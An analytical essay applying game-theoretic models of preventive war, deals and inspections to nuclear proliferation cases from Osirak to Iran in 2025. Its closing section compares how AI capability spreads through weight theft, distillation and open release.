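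This argument can be reconciled with Kroenig's findings, because in his most successful cases the suppliers provided people as well as plans. French engineers built the plants at Dimona and trained the Israelis who would use them. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. It therefore seems that a stolen design slowed Pakistan's programme and foreign experts sped it up. To estimate λ, A needs to know whether the supplier's engineers have come with the equipment and whether B's organisation can learn from them.

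Spies usually bring back only documents. During the Second World War, Soviet agents stole American blueprints and specifications for an atomic weapon. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* classes what they gained as explicit knowledge, which can be written down and copied. The documents spared Soviet scientists some of the choices that the Americans had faced, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train the people to run them. (A thief who copied the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make it up, would have the finished product and would need only the hardware to run it.)

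It is hard to establish how much time the theft saved. American analysts had also underestimated the Soviet uranium supply, so the gap between their forecasts and the date of the Soviet test does not measure the time saved. The date when spies delivered a document also does not show how long Soviet scientists would have needed to work out its contents themselves.

Theft also differs from open assistance because A may not notice it. A can raise its estimate of λ if it knows that a supplier is helping B, but if B steals A's designs unnoticed, B gets faster while A's estimate stays the same. Suppose, in the monopoly example, that A believes λ is 3 per cent when theft has raised it to 9. A puts B's chance of success over the next five periods at about 14 per cent, but the true chance is about 38 per cent. A would have attacked had it known about the theft, because 9 per cent is above its threshold.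 Undetected theft can therefore prevent an attack while making A more likely to lose its monopoly.

### Attacks before the help arrives

Even a small chance of outside help can provoke an attack before any help arrives. Suppose that B's own programme has a 3 per cent chance of success per period in the monopoly example, so A tolerates it. B then begins talks with a country that could give it everything it still lacks. If A sees a 4 per cent chance per period that the country will do so, B's total chance of getting the weapon in each period rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or about 6.9 per cent. That is just above the threshold, so A attacks, although the talks would most likely have gone on for years without result.

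Bas and Coe expect the danger of war to grow with the supplier's importance to the client. A superpower that backs a technologically modest state can change the balance more than another modest state could, so its possible involvement gives the client's rival more reason to attack. A client that depends more on this support is also more tempted to attack before it ends. In 2012 Bas and Coe knew of no study of whether nuclear assistance leads to conflict, so this part of their argument was untested.

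They advise suppliers to change transfers slowly, quietly and in step with the other side's patron. This advice suits conventional arms better than nuclear weapons. Slow changes help because A discounts losses further in the future. In the earlier example with foreseeable shifts, a fall in A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 caused a war when it came in one step but not in six. A supplier can deliver tanks in six batches, but the first nuclear weapon changes the balance all at once.

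Foreign help is hard to hide from the rival that matters most. French help to Israel surprised the United States, but according to Bas and Coe, Egypt knew about the Israeli programme long before it succeeded. Secret help also puts countries that receive none at risk. If A knows that suppliers often hide their transfers, it has to allow for hidden help when it estimates a rival's λ, and it may attack a B that has no supplier.

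In the model, a patron can prevent an immediate war by matching the help the other side gets. In the example where neither side has the weapon, A attacked when it had a 10 per cent chance of getting it in the next period and B had a 20 per cent chance. If A's patron raised A's chance to 20 per cent as well, the expected fall in A's chance of winning would shrink from 6.3 to 3.6 percentage points, and A would no longer attack. But the chance that at least one side gets the weapon in the next period would rise from 28 to 36 per cent, and in this example a side that gets it alone attacks the other. Matched help would therefore only postpone the war unless both sides got the weapon in the same period.

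## Deals, inspections and limited strikes in place of war

A can try to keep B from getting the weapon without going to war. It can pay B to stop its programme and send inspectors to check that it has, or it can bomb a few sites to gain time. Whether either option works better than war depends on how fast B could finish the weapon and how soon A would notice.

### What a deal needs

In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe ask when two rivals can agree to stop a nuclear programme. B promises not to work on the weapon, and in return A gives B a larger share of the stake. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

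They find that a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise have a conflict that reduces their combined payoff. In the earlier example, the weapon cuts A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 per period and δ is 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10. A knows that B is at the last stage of its programme. If B's chance of finishing, λ, is 10 per cent per period, A tolerates the programme, which leaves A with 7.87 and B with 2.13. To persuade B to stop, A would have to give it more than 2.13, and A would then be worse off than if it let B arm. If λ is 30 per cent, A attacks. War is worth 7.5 to A and 1.5 to B, so it destroys 1 of the 10, which a deal could preserve and divide between them.

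The deal must also make cheating unattractive. Let m be the chance that A detects B's cheating in a given period. The most A can offer B above its war value, and later take away, is the saved cost of war, cA + cB per period. B loses this if A catches it or if it succeeds, since a finished weapon reveals the cheating. In an early version of their theory, Bas and Coe show that when A would otherwise attack, a deal with a last-stage B is possible if

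[λ + m(1 − λ)](cA + cB) ≥ λ(p10 − p11).

| B's chance of finishing per period | Without a deal | Detection that a deal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tolerates the programme | No deal possible |
| 15% | A attacks | 35% |
| 20% | A attacks | 50% |
| 30% | A attacks | 86% |
| 40% | A attacks | No deal possible |

With λ at 40 per cent, even perfect detection cannot make a deal hold, because B is too likely to finish in the same period in which it starts to cheat. This depends on how fast B can finish compared with how fast A can respond. If A could respond within a month instead of a year, the same programme would have a much smaller λ per period, and a deal might hold.

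Reducing A's losses from war can either help or ruin a deal. Suppose λ is 30 per cent. If each side loses 0.1 per period from war, A would not attack, so it cannot enforce a deal by threatening to. At 0.075 it would attack, and a deal needs only a 43 per cent chance of detection. At 0.04 the threat is still credible, but peace avoids so little loss that A cannot offer B enough to stop it from cheating.

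### Early and late deals

Bas and Coe predict that deals are most likely when B's programme is rudimentary or when A believes it is close to success, and least likely in between. They report that the history of such deals supports this prediction. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, while a late one depends on the threat of immediate conflict. Deals are probably least likely at the intermediate stage because B is advanced enough to be tempted to cheat but not advanced enough for A to attack.

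A deal made late in the programme has to give B more than an early one. In the earlier example of a watched programme, B had a 20 per cent chance per period of passing the first stage and a 30 per cent chance of completing the second. A's position at the start was worth 7.85, so an early deal can give B at most 2.15, or about 0.215 per period. Once A knows that B is at the second stage, B will not comply for less than 0.24 per period, even if A is certain to detect cheating.

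The prospect of that better offer can make an early deal impossible. Suppose A detects all cheating, and B considers breaking an early deal worth 2.15. If A will attack when it finds B at the second stage, B can expect only 2.09 from the next period on, so it complies. If A will offer a late deal worth 0.25 per period, B can expect 2.34, so it cheats. A could threaten to refuse a late deal, but B knows that both sides would prefer one to war when the time came. Bas and Coe suggest that A might still carry out the threat to preserve its reputation with other states that could start programmes.

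Some states might therefore pursue nuclear technology partly to win concessions for giving it up. Carnegie Endowment (2018) cites a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators, who claimed that in 2003, after its secret work was exposed, Iran began to treat threats against its programme as opportunities. This is weak evidence for Bas and Coe's argument, because a government may decide to bargain only after its programme is exposed.

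### Buying off a programme without a threat

Spaniel (2019) argues that concessions can stop a programme even if A cannot credibly threaten war and neither side can make a binding promise. In his model, building the weapon is costly, and B does not build if A would attack or if the cost is too high. Otherwise, A immediately offers concessions in line with what the programme is worth to B, and B accepts.

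A simplified example shows why A would pay. Suppose the weapon would cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, and war costs each side 0.15 per period, so A would never attack. B can take 0.05 per period without the weapon and 0.25 with it. Building takes one period and costs 0.9. If A offers nothing, B builds and gets 1.35 after subtracting the cost of building, while A gets 7.75. If A instead gives B 0.15 per period, B gets 1.5 and would gain nothing by building, while A gets 8.5.

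A keeps paying because B would start building the weapon if the payments stopped. B doesn't build because the payments already give it much of what the weapon would bring, without the expense. The deal can hold without either side trusting the other's promises, as long as B keeps its ability to build.

Spaniel's theory and Bas and Coe's differ less than they seem to, since in both a deal has to save the two sides some waste. For Spaniel, that waste can be the cost of the weapon. Bas and Coe treat this cost as negligible, so conflict is the only waste left for a deal to avoid, though they also found that a costly programme makes a deal easier to enforce. Spaniel's argument is more useful if building is expensive and A can see it, while a country that can finish cheaply and in secret is closer to Bas and Coe's case.

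Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation* presents Spaniel's view that any explanation of the spread of nuclear weapons must explain why bargaining failed. One possible reason is that one state cannot check whether the other is keeping its side of the deal.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Benson and Wen (2012) compare a model in which states can arm secretly with one in which inspections let others verify what they do. They find that under most conditions, peace without new nuclear weapons is more likely with inspections. Since a deal leaves B better off than war, B should welcome inspections.

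Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state (B) often refuses inspections by a rival (A). Inspectors who can find a forbidden weapon can also learn where B's other forces are, how good they are and who might join a coup. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather use the information against B than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides fight or race to arm. A's options include invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and building up its own forces.

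With the numbers in the table, their conditions are strict when B is fast. If B has a 15 per cent chance of finishing in each period, a deal can survive inspections that raise A's chance of winning from 0.8 to just over 0.85. If B's chance is 30 per cent, the limit is 0.81. A fast B could gain by shutting out the inspectors and racing for the weapon, so A has to concede more, which makes attacking more tempting for A. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would always be a workable deal, however great the temptation to cheat. They assume that A can react before B gets far, which rules out cases like the bottom row of the table.

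How much secret information inspections reveal depends on what the deal limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, whereas bomb assembly is a small activity that B could hide at almost any military base, so inspectors checking for it would need access to many secret places. Openness also does more harm to a government that hides its corruption or the state of its army than to one whose press already reports on them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want arms control to restrict the valuable civilian uses.

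Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam could have had this motive as well as his wish to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons, and it would have given him a reason to obstruct inspectors even after Iraq had destroyed them.

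The arms races Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arming better inspections could have prevented. Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that if governments could accept inspections good enough to satisfy hawks, the hawks would have a weaker case. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic politics can also help, because uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

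### Three deals and the fear of disarming

A state that disarms may also doubt that the other side will leave it alone afterwards. In the watched-programme example, A accepts a late deal because its alternative is a war worth 7.5 to it. If B then dismantles its plants and returns to the first stage, the value to A of having no deal rises to 7.85. A would then gain by ending the deal and going back to watching B's programme. B can foresee this, so it would rather freeze its programme than dismantle it.

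In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant under international inspection, and the United States promised fuel oil, two civilian reactors and better relations. By then inspectors had found inconsistencies in North Korea's plutonium declarations, according to the Stimson Center, a research organisation. Lawrence writes that the deal prevented American military action, so the case fits Bas and Coe's claim that deals need a threat of conflict.

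The freeze was easy to monitor because plutonium production needs large plants. The centrifuge technology that Pakistan supplied from 1997 was much easier to hide. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plutonium plants had stood idle for eight years, and a fair assessment has to count that delay, though Lawrence notes that American analysts have often dismissed the deal as appeasement that was bound to fail. The United States was also slow to deliver what it had promised, which by Spaniel's logic gives the other side a reason to resume building.

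Libya went further in December 2003 and agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Its nuclear programme was still rudimentary, so this was an early deal in Bas and Coe's sense. Libya had defied American demands for years, perhaps more because it doubted that giving in would bring relief than because the threats were weak. Pauly makes a similar argument about Iraq.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. He had already given up his nuclear programme, so he could not use it to bargain. Keeping it might not have saved him, since Libya had struggled to use the centrifuges it bought and was far from building a bomb. Other governments could still conclude that a deal over weapons does not protect a ruler from an attack made for other reasons.

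Iran gave up less in its 2015 deal, which limited its enrichment and its stockpile of uranium. Coe and Vaynman consider these easier to inspect. Iran kept some of its centrifuges and all of its expertise, so it could threaten to resume what it had given up, as Spaniel's argument requires. The United States still withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran later exceeded the limits, and since 2025 Israel and the United States have attacked it.

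The models do not predict that A will abandon a deal that B is keeping and could quickly reverse. They treat A as one decision-maker with fixed interests, whereas a new American president rejected his predecessor's agreement. The think tank CNAS (2019) argues that Washington has repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes, and that this weakens American sanctions. The chance that A's next government will break the deal makes it worth less to B from the start, so A has to offer more or find a partner with few alternatives.

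### Strikes that buy time

If no deal is available, A can bomb B's plants without trying to conquer B. Suppose B is about to get the weapon, and a strike would delay it by d periods. A keeps its larger share of the stake for that long, which is worth p10 − p11 in each period. If the strike has a one-off cost, it pays when that cost is below

(p10 − p11)(1 − δ^d)/(1 − δ).

Suppose each period is a month, δ is 0.99, the shift in power is 0.3 and the strike causes a delay of 48 months. The strike is then worth 0.3 × 38.3, or about 11.5 times what the whole stake yields in a month. A one-year delay would be worth 3.4 times that monthly yield, a ten-year delay 21 times and a permanent one 30 times. The formula also applies to delays that A negotiates. With the same numbers, an eight-year freeze is worth 18.6 times the monthly yield, even if the deal then collapses.

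A limited strike can be better for A than accepting an armed B but still worse than war. Accepting an armed B is worth 55 to A, and a strike that delays B's arming by four years is worth 66.5 minus A's losses from the strike. If each side loses 0.05 per month from a decisive war, war is worth 75 to A, so A prefers it to the strike. If A instead lost 0.15 per month, war would be worth only 65, and A would prefer any such strike with losses below 1.5. Limited strikes therefore make most sense against rivals that A could defeat only with heavy losses.

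The formula assumes that B would otherwise have the weapon at once. If B has only a 2 per cent chance of finishing each month, the same four-year delay is worth about 7.6 months' stake instead of 11.5. A gains less by striking a slow programme early, and gives up the chance that B will fail on its own. Each month of delay is worth more against a fast programme, but if B can build quickly it can probably also rebuild quickly, so a strike may delay it by fewer months.

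Secrecy reduces the value of a strike further. If there is a 30 per cent chance that B has a secret second plant that would let it finish on schedule, the expected value falls from 11.5 to about 8. In principle, A could strike again whenever B came close to success, and each strike would be worthwhile if the first one was. But B will learn to bury and disperse its plants, which makes the next strike harder and the delay shorter.

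The formula also leaves out retaliation, escalation to a larger war and any change in B's determination. Petrovics (2021) warns that measures against proliferation can provoke dangerous reactions, citing research on Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. If a strike persuades B to put more people and money into its programme, d may be much shorter than one would estimate from the physical damage.

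A limited strike can also make a deal possible, because it can be a credible threat where war is not. But in Schram's model, A's skill at limited operations can lead B to take larger risks. A may also lose its inspectors after a strike, since B has little reason to let them back in to report on what survived. A would then have less information than before the attack for judging how much time it had gained.

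## What the historical record says about the models

States have bombed their rivals' nuclear sites more often than the few famous raids suggest, but mostly during wars that had begun for other reasons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He also describes attacks that governments seriously considered but never launched. The table lists the main cases.

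| Years | Potential attacker | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Germany (a plant in occupied Norway) | Attacks during a war |
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Considered |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Considered |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Considered |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq | Attack during a war |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Attack outside a war |
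| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Considered |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | Considered |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Iran | Attacks during a war |
| 1991 | United States | Iraq | Attacks during a war |
| 1991–94 | South Korea, United States | North Korea | Considered |
| 1993, 1998 | United States, Britain (1998) | Iraq | Attacks over obstructed inspections |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Attack outside a war |

Several of these plans depended on a third country, which the two-player models leave out. The Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African nuclear plant and got no encouragement. India wanted to work with Israel to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid that was cancelled at the last minute.

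In 1977 Israel proposed to Iran that they jointly strike Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iran was not interested. Three years later Iraq invaded Iran, and within days Iranian aircraft attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor. Once the two countries were at war, a raid on the reactor added little to the cost. That fits the models, in which a lower cost of war makes a state attack a programme it would otherwise tolerate. But a revolution had also replaced Iran's government since 1977, which could also explain the change.

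### Which rivals states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps ran the first large statistical test of decisions to attack nuclear programs. Their data cover every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the target was highly autocratic.

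Fuhrmann and Kreps's coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so it is almost three standard errors from zero. In 2020, other researchers reran the original code on the same data and got the same numbers. This rules out a computational error but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps coded the cases.

These factors correspond roughly to how much A stands to lose if B gets the weapon. For example, Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the absence of a major war between the two countries. He also notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. It is hard to tell how much the type of government explains this, because Britain and France, two of the democracies that built the bomb, were allies of the United States, the country best able to attack them.

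In a 2009 version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attackers. But in the models, a high enough cost of war rules out an attack, and Fuhrmann's own case histories are consistent with the models. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected high military costs, and Indian officials feared that the world would condemn a raid on Pakistan.

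The two findings may be compatible. If a test counts serious consideration and attack as the same outcome, it cannot detect a drawback of attacking that stops a government at the last moment. India, for example, would count as a positive case whether or not it launched an air strike.

Two countries' history of conflict and their types of government also change little from year to year. These factors help identify the rivalries in which an attack is likely, but they can't explain why Israel struck Iraq in 1981 rather than 1978.

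### Whether attacks follow alarming estimates

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe test whether potential attackers wait until a programme seems close to success. They divide the history of proliferation into episodes and start a new one whenever a programme has to go back to the first stage. Iraq's programme therefore makes up three episodes, separated by the Israeli strike of 1981 and the Gulf War of 1991. The test covers 22 episodes and leaves out the American and British programmes, which no state was in a position to attack.

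For each episode, Bas and Coe need to know when A was watching and what it believed. They count A as watching from the year of the first American estimate, or of the first serious consideration of an attack if that came earlier. A programme counts as "nearing success" when the lower end of the estimate's most likely range is four years away or less, so an estimate of three to eight years counts but one of five to six years does not.

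They conclude that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most interactions between a state seeking the weapon and a potential attacker. This contradicts earlier studies, which found that progress mattered little.

The four-year line is generous, since the American estimate of October 1946 put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Taken literally, that already places the Soviet programme within four years of success. Yet Bas and Coe's earlier article explains American restraint in those years by the belief that the bomb was still far off. The same estimate can hardly be evidence for both views.

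The measure also seems to fit the attacks governments discussed better than the ones they carried out. By Bas and Coe's coding, the Soviet Union saw South Africa's programme as nearing success after 1976, and Israel saw Pakistan's that way in 1979. Neither was attacked. But Bas and Coe assume that no potential attacker thought Iraq was nearing success before 1981, Iran between 1984 and 1988, or Syria before 2007, and all three were bombed. Iraq hit Iran's restarted programme in its first year. The raids on Iran are weak evidence against the model, because Fuhrmann describes them as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

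For their test, Bas and Coe added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Israel's strike on Syria to Fuhrmann and Kreps's data. They also assumed that the United States seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, and they made similar assumptions about Iran, but the results hold without these assumptions. They further assumed that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons without the Gulf War, so their evidence includes an outcome that never happened.

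Bas and Coe removed Pakistan's consideration of an attack on India in 1984 and the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, because they judged the motive to be retaliation or punishment. Fuhrmann agrees that the 1993 strike was punishment. But he writes that it significantly curtailed Iraq's work on one method of enrichment, whereas Bas and Coe say the attackers knew the sites were inactive.

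Bas and Coe used American estimates to represent what other governments believed where no other source was available. They defend this by pointing out that the United States often shares intelligence with potential attackers such as Israel and South Korea. This defense is less convincing for the Soviet Union or Egypt.

### How often intelligence misjudges programmes

A government that waits for the right moment to attack needs good estimates. Most of the American estimates in Bas and Coe's test come from a 2014 study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of that study, reports that the United States overestimated some programmes and underestimated others. According to Montgomery's 2010 count, which Koch cites in *Weapons grade*, the United States thought 16 countries were pursuing nuclear weapons and overestimated nine of them, including Libya,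 North Korea and Iran.

Montgomery blames many of these errors on policy. In his account, American warnings about North Korean enrichment became more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s. This would be a serious problem for Bas and Coe's test. If governments that already want a confrontation receive more alarming estimates, attacks could follow those estimates without being caused by them. North Korea is not the best example, however, since it did build its own centrifuges, probably by 2009.

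Other researchers rate the agencies more highly. Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, calculates that American and British estimates during the Cold War were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. He finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined almost 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct, and accuracy improved greatly in the 1960s.

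These figures partly measure different things. Montgomery counts countries suspected of seeking the bomb, while Bollfrass and Miller count individual assessments, so an agency can raise its score in their count by correctly reporting, year after year, that a country has no weapons programme. The models depend on the harder judgement of how soon an active programme will succeed.

British assessments of India were mostly sound, but its 1974 nuclear test still came as a surprise. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* reports that British analysts predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years, and India tested a device five years and four months later. The analysts had promised at least six months' warning of a test and did not give it, though they had added that India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. The same article finds that American,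 British and West German agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk from India and Argentina, except when they expected an arms race.

Bollfrass also finds that agencies assess a programme less accurately if it is large or relies on imports, and more accurately if international inspectors have better access. The finding on imports conflicts with Montgomery's view that the Khan network made its customers easier to watch. British and American intelligence had been watching Khan since early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

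### Attacks and programmes that never happened

The historical record is least informative about Debs and Monteiro's model, because in that model the threat of attack works mainly by deterring governments from starting nuclear programmes. Suppose that 20 governments want the bomb and that fear of attack by another state stops 15 of them from trying. That state tolerates four of the remaining five programmes and attacks one. A historian would find five programmes and one attack, and might conclude that the threat hardly mattered, although it had deterred three-quarters of the governments that wanted the bomb.

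Some attacks were also never discussed because they would not have been worthwhile. Bas and Coe accept that this may be true of attacks on the programmes of Australia, Egypt, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Iran under the Shah. Their results do not change if they drop all six, but that leaves only 16 episodes, several of which involve the same rivals.

Secrecy distorts the count of attacks that governments considered. Historians can read American deliberations about China in some detail but have far fewer records of what Soviet, Israeli or Iranian leaders discussed. A gap in the data may therefore reflect a closed archive rather than a lack of interest in attacking.

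### China and the beliefs of presidents

With so few cases, individual decisions can be more informative than the statistics. Fuhrmann writes that in the early 1960s, as China approached its first nuclear test, President John F. Kennedy was deeply concerned about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Kennedy was killed in November 1963. In September 1964, weeks before the test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

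American interest in an attack declined as China came closer to the bomb. One would expect the opposite from an attacker who waits for the danger to become imminent.

In *All Options on the Table* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues instead that leaders' beliefs about nuclear proliferation and about the particular adversary shape whether they consider preventive war. Kennedy believed that the spread of nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, while Johnson was less alarmed. Whitlark looks for beliefs that leaders held before they took office, so that she does not have to infer them from the decisions she wants to explain.

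In the models' terms, Whitlark's argument is that a leader who fears proliferation more expects a larger loss if B arms, and so attacks at a lower λ. In the models, A's expectations are given and don't change. If she is right, B's risk of being attacked can change as soon as A has a new leader.

The Chinese case does not prove that beliefs were decisive. State Department analysts argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. In Bas and Coe's models, A never attacks if the shift in power is smaller than the combined costs of war, however close B is to success. Johnson may have found the analysts' argument convincing, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would have rejected it in 1964.

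### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are hard to explain with a model in which A waits to strike, since neither country was about to build a bomb. Critics of the 1981 strike even doubt that its target, the Osirak reactor, was well suited to making plutonium. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and it was under international safeguards.

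Israel did have a reason to act before the reactor started. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin cited this risk in explaining why Israel didn't wait. The models hold the cost of war constant, so they leave out this kind of deadline. If that cost will soon rise sharply, A may have to strike a programme that it could otherwise have watched safely for years.

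Fuhrmann also quotes Begin as saying that an Iraqi bomb would have meant "Another Holocaust". Whitlark stresses beliefs like this one, but Begin had been in office since 1977, so his beliefs alone do not explain why he waited until 1981 to attack.

The United States and Israel reached different decisions about the same Syrian reactor. The United States discovered the site in 2005, and in 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or announced justification. Israel then destroyed the reactor itself.

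Syria's progress was the same for both governments, so it cannot explain why they decided differently. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States, as Fuhrmann and Kreps's results would suggest. The two governments may also have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium. After the invasion of Iraq, which he had ordered in 2003, Bush had reason to be wary of attacking on incomplete evidence. A fixed belief about proliferation therefore cannot explain both of his decisions.

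Both targets were also easy to disable because, as Fuhrmann points out, each programme depended on one main facility. He thought an attack on Iran would be much less likely to succeed because Iran had spread its work over many sites.

### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on the main enrichment sites. By then Iran had gone far beyond the limits of the 2015 deal. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This was enough for about nine bombs if Iran enriched it further to weapons grade, which would have taken weeks.

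Iran had nearly completed the first of Bas and Coe's two stages. But it had been enriching to 60 per cent since 2021, so its ability to make bomb material quickly was not new. It is harder to judge whether Iran had begun the second stage. American intelligence agencies said publicly in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel claimed to have new evidence that Iran was working to turn its uranium into one. If Israel was right, the attack fits a government that waits for signs of the second stage, but if the American agencies were right, it was a preventive war against a country that had stopped short of the bomb.

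A long halt like this is also a problem for Bas and Coe's model, in which B always keeps working on the weapon when there is no deal. Iran instead seems to have treated the ability to build one as useful in itself. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) considers why that ability did not protect Iran. Iranian threats to build a weapon would have been credible and seemed to have a reasonable chance of success, but they also risked provoking the attack Iran wanted to avoid.

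The loss of monitoring explains the timing of the attack less well. Iran restricted inspections in 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022, and the agency could no longer keep track of Iran's centrifuges. This gave Israel more reason to suspect a hidden effort. But inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the stockpile, and their access did not change sharply just before the attack. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly over undeclared nuclear material and activities from years earlier, but by then Israel had been preparing to attack for months.

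The biggest change was that Israel could expect to lose less by attacking Iran. In autumn 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia on which Iran relied for retaliation, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Eisenstadt, writing before the strikes, reported that many Israeli officials saw Iran's weakness as a unique opportunity. In the monopoly example, a fall in each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.05 per period is enough to make A attack a programme with a 10 per cent chance of success, even though B has made no progress. Israel also had a reason to act soon, because Iran could be expected to rebuild its defences.

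Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that he ordered preparations for an attack in November 2024, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, because he expected Iran to rush for a bomb once it had lost its allies' protection. On this account, the same weakness reduced the harm Israel could expect from attacking and raised Israel's estimate of λ. The models treat these as separate quantities, and a case in which both changed at once cannot show which mattered more. Still, the date of the order suggests that the reduced harm mattered more than any discovery made in 2025. Iran was a target in the first place because of its large stockpile.

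Whitlark's approach helps explain the American decision more than the Israeli one. Netanyahu had called for action against Iran for years, so his beliefs do not explain why Israel attacked when it did. Earlier American presidents had refused to bomb the enrichment plants, but Donald Trump agreed to. He had not attacked them in his first term, though, when Iran's programme was smaller and its defences were stronger.

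After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was. Eisenstadt had warned that a preventive attack would probably not be a one-off. Any decision about whether to attack again would now rest on much poorer information about how much material Iran still had.

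## How fast and how visibly AI capability spreads

AI capability can spread in four ways. A rival can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It can acquire the research ideas behind the model, or distil the model by training its own on the model's outputs. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download.

| Route | How sudden the gain is | What the recipient still lacks | Whether the loser would notice |
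|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Complete at once | Hardware to run many copies, staff who can build the next model | Possibly not |
| Theft or movement of research ideas | Gradual | Hardware for training, engineers, data | Often late or never |
| Distillation | Partial, over weeks or months | Hardware, continued access to the stronger model | Often, unless the recipient buys the outputs from someone else |
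| Open release | Complete at once, for everyone | Hardware, staff to adapt the model | Yes, but not who uses it |

### Stolen weights

In Bas and Coe's two-stage model, stealing an AI model's weights would be like passing both stages in a single period. But the thief does not get the people who built the AI model, and the copy falls behind as the victim develops better ones. If a comparable open model would have appeared four months later, the thief gains four months. Stealing a model that the developer has not yet released gains the thief more time.

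A developer may not notice that its model's weights have been stolen, because the thief takes only a copy. Protection therefore depends mostly on keeping thieves out, and public assessments give little reason to think that developers could keep out a determined state. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security. Only the highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and according to the report, reaching it would take much more investment over several years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tightened the protection of its weights in May 2025 with the aim of stopping most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Developers may have improved their defences since then.

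State-linked hackers have already stolen military AI software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built, which parts it used and who supplied them. Anthropic could see this activity because the group used Claude. A more careful group could have run an open model on its own machines, where Anthropic could not have observed it.

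### Research ideas

Ideas spread legally when researchers publish or change jobs, and illegally through espionage. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood testified to a US House committee that China could acquire American AI technology through economic theft, espionage and distillation.

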